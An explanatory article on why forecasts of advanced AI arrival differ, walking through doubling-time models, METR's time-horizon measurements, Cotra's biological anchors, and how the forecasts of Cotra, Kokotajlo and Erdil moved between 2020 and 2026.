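# Why AI timeline forecasts disagree and what could bring them together

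## How a timeline forecast turns judgements into a date

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or outperforming human experts at nearly every intellectual task. A full forecast is a probability distribution over dates, with some chance of reaching that level by 2028, a higher chance by 2035, and usually some probability left for the second half of the century. Some forecasters survey researchers, some pool many people's guesses on prediction platforms, and some build mathematical models that extend measured trends. It is easiest to see how a forecaster arrives at a date in the models, because modellers have to write their assumptions down as numbers.

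Careful forecasters with much the same evidence still give very different dates. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for "full automation" was 2040. These are different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and such a system could exist for years before machines took over every human job. The thirteen-year gap therefore reflects both a disagreement between the two forecasters and the different milestones they were forecasting.

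### The simplest model

A model of this kind needs a milestone, a measure of progress towards it, and an assumption about how the measure grows. The milestone is the level of ability that the forecaster is trying to put a date on. The measure is a quantity that already rises as AI improves. Forecasters usually start by assuming that this quantity doubles at a regular interval, called its doubling time. The numbers put into the model, such as the doubling time and the level that counts as reaching the milestone, are its parameters.

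With steady doubling, the date follows from one line of arithmetic:

time remaining = log2(required level / current level) × doubling time

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the required level and today's level is the number of doublings needed. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. They take about 5 years if each doubling takes six months, and about 3.3 years if each takes four. A millionfold gap takes about 10 years at six months per doubling.

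Setting the required level ten times too high adds 3.3 doublings to the forecast, or 20 months at six months each, whether the gap was a thousandfold or a millionfold. An error in the doubling time, by contrast, lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion, so it moves the date more when the milestone is further off.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic followed almost exactly this plan in *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which they wrote for the scenario *AI 2027*. Their milestone was the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. They measured progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person needs. They took 15 minutes as the current level, the horizon at which the best public model then succeeded 80% of the time, and 4.5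 months as the central doubling time. They disagreed about the required level, for which Lifland's central figure was 10 years of human work and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.

They count in working time, with 2,000 hours to the year, so Jurkovic's 1.5 months is 250 hours, or a thousand times the starting level of 15 minutes. As in the toy example, reaching it takes ten doublings, which at 4.5 months each is 3.7 years. Lifland's 10 years is 80,000 times the starting level, which takes a little over sixteen doublings, or 6.1 years. An eightyfold disagreement about the required level therefore changes the date by less than two and a half years.

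That holds only while the doubling time stays constant. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a probability of 40% or more to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, by 10% in their model. They each gave a probability of 10% to the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% more time. The table applies these rules to their central figures, counting from March 2025.

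| How the doubling time changes | Jurkovic's requirement (1.5 months) | Lifland's requirement (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2.4 years (2027) | 3.1 years (2028) |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 3.7 years (2028) | 6.1 years (2031) |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 5.9 years (2031) | 14 years (2039) |

In the top row, the required level barely affects the date. Each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, so any number of them takes at most ten times as long as the first, or 45 months. AI would meet even a requirement of a thousand years of human work before the end of 2028. In the bottom row, it meets the same two requirements eight years apart. The full simulation also speeds progress up as AI begins to help with research, adds about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies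 have better models in-house than they have released.

### What forecasters can measure and what they must judge

The current level is the most certain of the inputs. Researchers give a model a set of tasks, record which ones it completes, and compare them with the time people took. The past doubling time can also be measured, but it depends on the start date the analyst chooses. METR (2026), the research organisation that introduced the time horizon, put the doubling time at about 196 days across all its data and about 131 days counting only from 2023. These are close to the six and four months in the toy example, and which of them will hold for the next five years is a matter of opinion. Lifland and Jurkovic considered figures of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months, from different periods and sets of tasks, and chose 4.5 months by weighing the longer record against the faster recent trend.

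Nobody can measure the required level, because no system has reached the milestone yet, so Lifland's estimate relied heavily on judgement. Lifland first put the requirement at 6 months for real work at an AI company, with task lengths based on how long the best people take. Lifland then raised it to 10 years, because a given score means less on METR's test tasks and with METR's way of timing people. The 80% interval ran from 1 month to 1,200 years. In a note added in December 2025, the authors say the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and that they see no way round this while the evidence is so thin.

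Such judgements can also change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required time horizon for a similar milestone from 3 years to 1 because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was so impressive. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about half a year. By August the group had grown unhappy with time horizons as a measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to fully automated coding.

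Many models instead track effective compute, which changes the form of this problem without removing it. Effective compute is training computation adjusted upward for improvements in software efficiency. If programmers find a way to train an equally able model with a fifth of the computation, each unit of computation counts for five times as much as before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that computation grows 2.6-fold a year in the near term, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026. Together, these rates make effective compute grow thirteenfold a year, doubling in a little over three months.

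Effective compute is an input to AI, but the milestone concerns what AI can do, so the modeller also has to estimate how much capability a given increase in effective compute produces. In METR's model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Nobody knows how steep the curve is. The note's range implies that moving from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. Moving from 50% to 99% takes about a thousand times more at one end of the range and about 240 million times more at the other. If effective compute grows at a constant thirteenfold a year, that would take under three years at one end and seven and a half at the other. The note calls its parameter values "educated guesses", and its author spent about 15 hours on the whole exercise.

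### Medians and tails

Most parameters are uncertain, so modellers rarely run the formula just once. They give each parameter a range of values, draw one value from each range at random, compute a date, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by a given year is the model's probability that it will arrive by then. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. In a simulation, half the runs reach the milestone by that date.

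Two people can agree on the median but disagree about how late the date could be. The time-horizon model gave a median of 2027 with both Lifland's and Jurkovic's inputs, but the 80% interval ended in 2039 for Lifland and in 2033 for Jurkovic. The table above explains much of this difference. In the runs where growth speeds up, a high requirement adds little time, and those runs make both medians earlier. In the runs where growth is steady or slows, Lifland's higher requirement adds years.

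Older forecasts show the same thing on a larger scale. In a review of forecasts available in 2022, the research organisation Epoch AI listed a median of 2040 for the researcher Ajeya Cotra and 2039 for users of the prediction platform Metaculus. Cotra's forecast reached 90% in 2077 and left a 3% chance of arrival after 2100, while the Metaculus forecast reached 90% in 2193 and left a 17% chance. Epoch AI linked very long tails in the models it reviewed to futures in which AI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen. Someone who takes that possibility seriously can have the same median as someone who dismisses it, if the first person also gives more weight to very early dates.

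The longer tail is usually on the right, since a milestone can arrive only a few years early but many decades late. The most likely year, the mode, therefore often falls well before the median. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines Kokotajlo's distribution at that time for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own median, for a somewhat different milestone, was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions, with one side stressing that AI could transform the world within a few years and the other that it will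 more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements were true of Ord's own forecast. This seems to explain much of the public argument, but not all of it, since Ord's median and Kokotajlo's were eight years apart.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticises several newspapers for comparing the group's old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, or with the date that the group's new model gives when every parameter is set to its median value. That last date may not be the model's median, because the formula multiplies some parameters and takes logarithms of others. Kokotajlo's forecast did move later over those months, but comparing different kinds of figures could not show by how much.

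### Where forecasts part

Some disagreements are about the value of a parameter. Lifland and Jurkovic ran the same model with different numbers, and anyone can swap the numbers to see how the date changes. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to make progress on, because both sides know which quantity they would have to study.

Other judgements concern the structure of the model, meaning which quantities it contains and how they affect one another. In May 2025 Lifland revised the time-horizon model after outside criticism, and its median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest single change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort, moved the median by 13 months. Forecasts differ more when the models are of entirely different types. Epoch AI gave a median of 2052 for a model based on when AI developers will be able to afford as much computation as nature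 needed to produce human intelligence. It gave a median later than 2100 for a model based on little more than how long people have tried to build such an AI without success.

The same assumption can be an adjustable parameter in one model and a fixed part of the structure in another. The AI Futures Project's later model has 33 parameters, one of which sets whether time horizons grow superexponentially. METR reports that this parameter alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has 8 parameters, leaves out time horizons and excludes this kind of superexponential growth by design. The smaller model still gave a median date of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research, and METR concluded that the larger model's results hold up fairly well when the model is simplified. This suggests that a few central quantities matter more than the number of parts, but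 the evidence is modest because METR took several of its parameter values from earlier timeline models.

Forecasters may also be predicting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The wording of a survey question can also shift the answers by decades. Forecasts can differ because of unstated assumptions too. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had never been clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of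 them had been assuming no slowdown. Their forecasts since then assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is likely could accept every parameter in its model and still give a later date.

Clarifying definitions and conditions removes only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

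## Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil: three forecasts followed from 2020 to 2026

Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have publicly questioned one another's dates, and enough of their reasoning is on record to show why those dates differ. This account begins with a model that Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released as a draft report in 2020.

### The biological anchors model

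Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The approach treats computation as the main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. Nobody knew how much computation such a system would need, so Cotra used six comparisons with nature, called biological anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another was all the computation evolution performed to produce the human brain. A third was based on the size of the human genome. The other three estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network comparable to the brain.

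The cost of training a network comes from multiplying three quantities:

training computation = computation per second of thought × number of training examples × seconds of thought per example

The last of these is the horizon, roughly how long the AI has to act before it finds out whether it did well. Someone balancing a broom finds out within a second, while someone running a company may wait months. If each example takes a day instead of a second, training needs 86,400 times as much computation. Cotra's three brain-sized networks had short, medium and long horizons.

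Computation is counted in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations of a computer. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra's estimates for transformative AI ran from 10^24 FLOP, at the low end of the lifetime comparison, to 10^52 at the high end of the evolution comparison. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026. At that rate each factor of ten takes 1.8 years, so steady growth would reach the bottom of the range in about 2022 and the top in about 2072. (Cotra's model also limited how far better algorithms could lower the requirement, which makes its later dates later still.)

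The date therefore depends on how much weight each comparison gets. Cotra gave the six comparisons 90% of the weight, most of it on the brain-sized networks, and kept 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. According to Epoch AI's summary, this gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050.

The anchors made little difference in hindsight, though they did look strange and many critics attacked them. Astral Codex Ten reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that the result barely changes if one keeps only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days. The large error was in the growth rate of effective compute, which actually grew about 10.7-fold a year. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, about what Cotra's forecast required, takes nearly 22 years at the rate she expected and less than 12 at the actual rate.

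Most of the error came from software, the input Cotra said she had studied least. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. Her model used about 30% a year, but the rate for leading AI systems turned out to be about 200%. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of distributions.

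### Cotra's three kinds of disagreement

Cotra also replied to a forecaster who preferred 2032 to her date of 2050. She described three reasons why one person, Bob, might reject the forecast of another, Alice.

Bob may know facts that Alice does not. Suppose Alice has not looked closely at hardware, and Bob has done solid research showing that optical computing will make progress faster than she assumed. Alice will often adopt his estimate.

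Bob may also have modelled something in detail that Alice only guessed at. In Cotra's example, Alice agrees that early AI systems will earn money that companies can reinvest in research, but she has guessed the path of spending, while Bob models it and gets an earlier date. Alice may hesitate to adopt his model, because she may have made another simplification that errs in the opposite direction, and correcting only one could make her forecast worse. Still, Bob can usually make progress by arguing that his model is better.

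Two forecasters may also know the same facts and accept the same structure, but intuitively weigh the considerations behind a debatable number differently. Cotra thought that most large and lasting disagreements about timelines were of this kind, including the one she was discussing. She guessed that the other forecaster thought she gave too much weight to the idea that AI would need training on long-horizon tasks. She also suspected that they disagreed about markets. If transformative AI needed only a little more computation than existing systems, one might expect those systems to be earning more already, and Cotra took this as a reason for later dates. The other forecaster largely accepted this diagnosis, but thought that deep learning's recent successes and heavy corporate investment mostly offset the market argument.

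Cotra expected such disagreements to change slowly. People weigh the considerations in their heads, where the process is hard to inspect and depends on dozens of other beliefs. An argument about something else, such as how suddenly AI will take off, might finally change someone's date. Persuasion often takes long conversations in person, and an argument that convinces one person may do nothing for another. Bets on nearer events could help, but people worry about being right on the large question and losing on a technicality. Cotra also suggested surveying people whose judgement a given forecaster respects, provided they had heard the best arguments on both sides. She thought her colleagues were right that the biggest disagreements lay in the intuitive weights, but underestimated how hard those were to shift, and so put too little effort into facts and modelling.

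Later changes to Cotra's model suggest that facts and modelling can move a forecast more than she expected. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got about 2030. Together the two changes moved the date by 23 years, more than the 18 years between 2032 and 2050. However, much of the data did not exist in 2020, and Cotra's downward adjustment for software was an intuitive judgement.

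### The 2023 dialogue: Cotra and Kokotajlo

In November 2023, Habryka brought the three forecasters together for a three-hour written discussion, published as *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo was then at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch AI. Habryka asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063).

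Kokotajlo regarded Cotra's model, with Davidson's additions, as the best available, having compared it with about half a dozen others in 2020. But he put the computation required a few factors of ten lower than Cotra did, because he gave less weight to the comparison with the human brain and thought developers could do nearly all the training on short tasks. He suggested, for example, 100 trillion short predictions plus 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If a short prediction counts as one second of thought, the two parts take equal amounts of computation, so adding the long tasks only doubles the total. In Cotra's medium-horizon case, as Kokotajlo remembered it, the average example took between ten thousand and a million seconds, which requires ten thousand to a million times as much computation as training on one-second examples.

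By 2023 Cotra agreed with much of this. She now saw language models trained on short tasks, plus a good deal of tinkering, as the default route. Davidson's work had also settled an earlier dispute about how much AI would speed up research before it could replace researchers. Disagreement about the basic route could no longer explain a ninefold difference in odds or an extra decade of waiting, but their medians were still nine years apart.

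The remaining disagreement was mostly about practical obstacles. Cotra pointed out that language models were much worse than people at learning something new from a few examples and still behaved erratically on strange or hostile inputs. She thought developers could work around both problems, but only with larger models or more engineering. She had also expected the AI products of 2023 to arrive in 2021. Kokotajlo admitted he had underestimated this kind of delay because he had assumed at least one company would eagerly take the fastest route. But he thought it added a few years and did not change the computation required. He also expected AI companies to use automated engineers internally long before the wider economy did.

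They disagreed about what those engineers would achieve. Kokotajlo thought his team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster with an AI that acted like a remote engineer at ten times human speed. Cotra expected the first system that looked like such an engineer to fall well short of a tenfold speed-up, and the larger gains to come after people had reorganised their work around it.

Small differences over requirements mattered more than usual in 2023, because companies could still increase computation quickly by spending more. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which growth would slow because it would depend on building new chip factories and data centres. She gave about a 25% chance that AI would reach the milestone before then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. A slightly higher estimate of the requirements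 could therefore push a forecast into the period of slower growth and delay it by years. Habryka judged that all these differences explained some of the gap between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, but probably not most of it.

Cotra doubted that argument could settle the rest of their disagreement. She said the difference between her 25% and Kokotajlo's 50% was small enough that one modest piece of evidence could account for it, and that it is very hard to establish whether a vague impression should count for that much. Kokotajlo felt that they agreed qualitatively and disagreed only about quantities, which is close to what Cotra had meant by a difference in intuitive weight.

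### Erdil and confidence in a whole class of models

Erdil's median was 27 years later than Cotra's because he doubted the model itself, not because he would have put very different numbers into it. He said he would agree with Cotra about remote jobs if he took Davidson's version of the model to be basically right. But he gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would look back and think it had captured all or most of what mattered. If it had not, he saw no other clear path to human-level AI, and his dates became much later.

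A rough calculation shows how this produces a median of 40 years. Cotra gave about 15% to a future at least as slow as Erdil's median one, and so about 85% to a faster one. If Erdil shares that view in the half of cases where the model is right, those cases contribute about 42 percentage points to the chance of arrival within 40 years. The other half must then contribute about 8 points to reach 50%, which requires a 15% chance of arrival within 40 years when the model is wrong. If his confidence in the model rose from 50% to 80%, his median would move to about the point where Cotra's forecast reaches 60%, probably only a few years after her median. Better estimates of computation or software progress would do little to reduce this part of the disagreement.

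The same thing happens inside a single organisation. When Epoch AI asked its staff in 2022 how much they trusted various forecasting models, one respondent gave 83% of the weight to biological anchors and 8% to a model based mainly on how long people had tried to build such AI without success. Another gave these two models 42% and 50%. Applied to the models' published probabilities, the first respondent's weights give about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and the second's give about 26%, although both used the same models.

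Cotra thought 50% was too low. She argued that the idea that AI improves as computation grows covers many routes, from agents built on language models to simulating evolution, and that it was the basis of nearly every old forecast that had come close to predicting when AI would become interesting. She thought even someone who started at 50% should have raised that figure a lot after recent progress. Erdil replied that he too expected more computation to produce more interesting systems, even if it never led to human-level AI, so recent progress did less to distinguish the two possibilities than Cotra thought.

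He also distrusted his own ability to judge such arguments. He had once considered the evolution anchor a solid upper limit on the computation required. Later he noticed that it ignored a selection effect, since anyone estimating how much computation evolution took must live on a planet where it succeeded. The correction turned out not to matter, but because he had missed it at first, he suspected there were others he had not found. This is a fair reason for a wide forecast, but it does not by itself determine how much later the date should be, because an unknown factor could also make AI arrive sooner.

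Kokotajlo asked Erdil why solving the remaining problems after 2030 should take 30 years rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that he was giving the betting odds he would accept "based on intuition". He put a one-in-three chance on more than 75 years and one in five on more than 175.

### How far each milestone would have moved them

Towards the end, Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario as a thought experiment that ran about a year ahead of his median forecast. He asked each person how likely they would consider human-level AI by 2027 as each stage came true.

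| Stage in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: a general-purpose agent becomes hugely popular | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: AI roughly doubles the productivity of researchers at AI companies | 90% | 75% | 30% |
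| Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil read the evidence in much the same way and differ mainly in where they start. This is easier to see in odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not) than in percentages, which make the evidence's effect on the three look very different. Between the start and mid-2025, Kokotajlo's odds rise ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's nearly sevenfold. Kokotajlo's odds are about 16 times Erdil's at the start and 21 times in mid-2025, so four stages of shared evidence would not have brought them any closer.

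Their forecasts converge only at the stage where AI takes over the research, and even that depended on how Erdil interpreted the stage. He took it to mean that AI could run nearly the whole company. If AI could automate research but not the company's other work, he said, he might raise his 30% only slightly, or not at all. Cotra thought such an AI was quite possible, because developers could train a system specifically for research without giving it the general learning ability that people have.

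That ability, known as transfer, was the clearest crux between Cotra and Erdil. They discussed an AI trained on several kinds of video game and then given a kind it had never seen, such as its first shooting game. If it became decent after the equivalent of an hour's play, Erdil would move his forecast substantially earlier, closer to Cotra's. If Cotra saw very strong transfer, she would move hers towards Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo did not regard transfer as a crux, since he expected AI to automate research without it.

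### What happened to the milestones

Erdil had also expected that in his median world, AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and that in ten years individual AI companies would earn perhaps $30 billion a year. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, after less than two years, and OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in 2026, after about three years.

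About a year and a half after the dialogue, Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts on a podcast. Erdil said he had been too pessimistic on both counts and had cut his median for remote work from 40 years to 30. Revenue had influenced him more than mathematics. He had expected revenue growth to slow as companies got larger, but OpenAI's revenue had been roughly tripling each year. Mathematicians make up a tiny part of the economy, whereas most jobs need planning, common sense and the ability to adapt when something goes wrong, and progress on those seemed much slower to him. Anthropic's Claude had recently needed about 72 hours to get through one cave in Pokémon, even though its training data included countless guides to the game.

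Matthew Barnett, Erdil's colleague at Epoch AI, asked why Erdil had not moved his forecast even earlier. If each new piece of evidence makes a forecast earlier, the forecaster can predict the next revision and should make it now. Erdil replied that he had not revised his forecast often enough to conclude that it was biased. That is reasonable after two or three revisions but becomes harder to defend with each further one in the same direction.

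Cotra's forecast also moved earlier. She had helped to fund new tests of AI agents, with tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected AI to master them in two to three years. By early 2025 it looked likely to take one to one and a half years. She had also expected a personal assistant good enough to book her flights and restaurants, but that had not appeared. She wrote in a comment under the dialogue that if both had happened, her dates would have matched Kokotajlo's. She now relied heavily on engineers at METR and at the safety organisation Redwood Research, who knew the arguments and used AI far more than she did. This resembles her earlier idea of changing minds through a survey of people one trusts, although here she chose the people herself.

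In March 2026, Cotra revised her forecast again on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January she had predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. She raised this to more than 100 hours because a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours. She still put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year at about 10%, but wrote that she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out.

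Kokotajlo's scenario is harder to score because several of its stages were vague, as one participant had warned at the time. Its early stages came true later than he predicted. By November 2026 AI was speeding up research at the leading companies, so much of the mid-2025 stage had arrived. Patel (2026) argued for this speedup in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, drawing on a new METR report on Anthropic. But AI had not yet taken over all the research at any company or met the condition in Habryka's original question. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because such models still lacked basic learning abilities.

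The updates announced in 2023 therefore cannot be checked one by one. Kokotajlo had said that once researchers' productivity doubled, he would be 90% confident of human-level AI by 2027, but he was imagining a doubling in 2025, which would leave two more years. Erdil had agreed that a demonstration of transfer would probably change his forecast substantially, but when he cut his median to 30 years, he stressed revenue as the evidence.

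### The November 2026 debate

When Kokotajlo and Erdil met again on Patel's podcast, they disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel, Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. Patel had expected a debate but found far more agreement. Both thought the difference between their estimates was not huge and that society needed a serious plan in either case.

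Erdil traced the difference to disagreement over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company's AI finds ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data more efficiently, which produces better AI, which finds further improvements. This loop could run out quickly, or it could continue through many tenfold gains and give perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence justified only a 10–20% chance of the longer run within three years. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He thought progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and he expected weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear along the way. In 2023 he had dismissed poor transfer as an obstacle for much the same reason.

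Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. The video game prediction is close to the 2023 test of transfer, though an AI could beat every game after long practice on each and still be slow to learn a new one.

How much the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil has narrowed depends on how one measures it. In 2023 their median dates for replacing 99% of remote jobs were 36 years apart. In 2026 the gap was 13 years, between Kokotajlo's 2027 for superintelligence and Erdil's 2040 for full automation. Full automation sounds at least as demanding as replacing 99% of remote jobs, so Erdil's date for the original question has probably moved at least 23 years earlier. Kokotajlo's has hardly moved in comparison, although his forecasts drifted later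 in between. At the start of 2026 his median for automating a company's coding alone was late 2029, before he and his colleagues brought it forward to mid-2028.

The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates has not clearly shrunk as a ratio of the time remaining. In 2023, Erdil's date was ten times as far away as Kokotajlo's. In late 2026, Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence was roughly one year away and Erdil's date for full automation was roughly thirteen. Kokotajlo would presumably give a later date for full automation than for superintelligence, which would lower the ratio. Their odds on a fast outcome in the near future do seem to have moved closer. Kokotajlo's odds on human-level AI by 2027 were about 16 times Erdil's. His odds on an intelligence explosion before 2029 are at least 4 times Erdil's, or 9 times using the bottom of Erdil's range.

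## METR's time horizon: one set of measurements, several curves

When Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil compared forecast dates in 2023, they had no common measure of AI agents' progress, so they argued about hypothetical video games and engineers. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced such a measure, the time horizon, which rates an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete.

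According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's 2025 announcement of the paper, AI agents often know how to do each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together. A task that takes a person longer usually has more steps, so METR's measure can reasonably use that time as a stand-in for difficulty.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. (One very slow attempt distorts a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.) Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then runs each AI model on every task six times and, as METR's *Task-Completion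 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve amounts to a simple rule about odds:

odds of success = (50% horizon / task length)^k

The exponent k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the ratio is one, so success and failure are equally likely. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and for the odds to fall from that level at 25 minutes to even at 137 minutes, k has to be about 0.8. Each doubling of task length then divides the odds by nearly 1.8, so GPT-5 should succeed at about 36% of tasks that take a person four and a half hours, twice its 50% horizon.

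The choice between the 50% and 80% horizons matters to a forecaster because GPT-5's two horizons are about two and a half doublings apart, which is most of a year's progress at recent rates. The size of the gap depends on how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether the chance of success halves with each fixed addition to a task's length, as it would if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5 instead of METR's estimate of 25.

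People often misread the number. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, not its chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, so METR compares them with a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project could finish sooner.

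The graph spread despite these qualifications. It put every leading model since 2019 on one scale, in hours, and the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which made the trend easy to extend. The AI Futures Project, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called the underlying benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, described the graph as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. From 2025, forecasters who disagreed about much else could start from the same plot.

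### One record, three doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. At the seven-month rate, they calculated, AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month within five years. In January 2026 METR released a second version of the measurements, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

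The table shows the doubling times under both versions. The last column starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, and extends each version 1.1 rate until the horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes about eight and a half doublings.

| Models counted | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Growth per year (version 1.1) | Horizon of a working year |
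|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | late 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | late 2027 |

Changing the starting year moves the date by two and a half years, even with the required level fixed. The choice of tasks matters too. Version 1.1 made progress since 2023 look about a fifth faster, largely because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks and thinks they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

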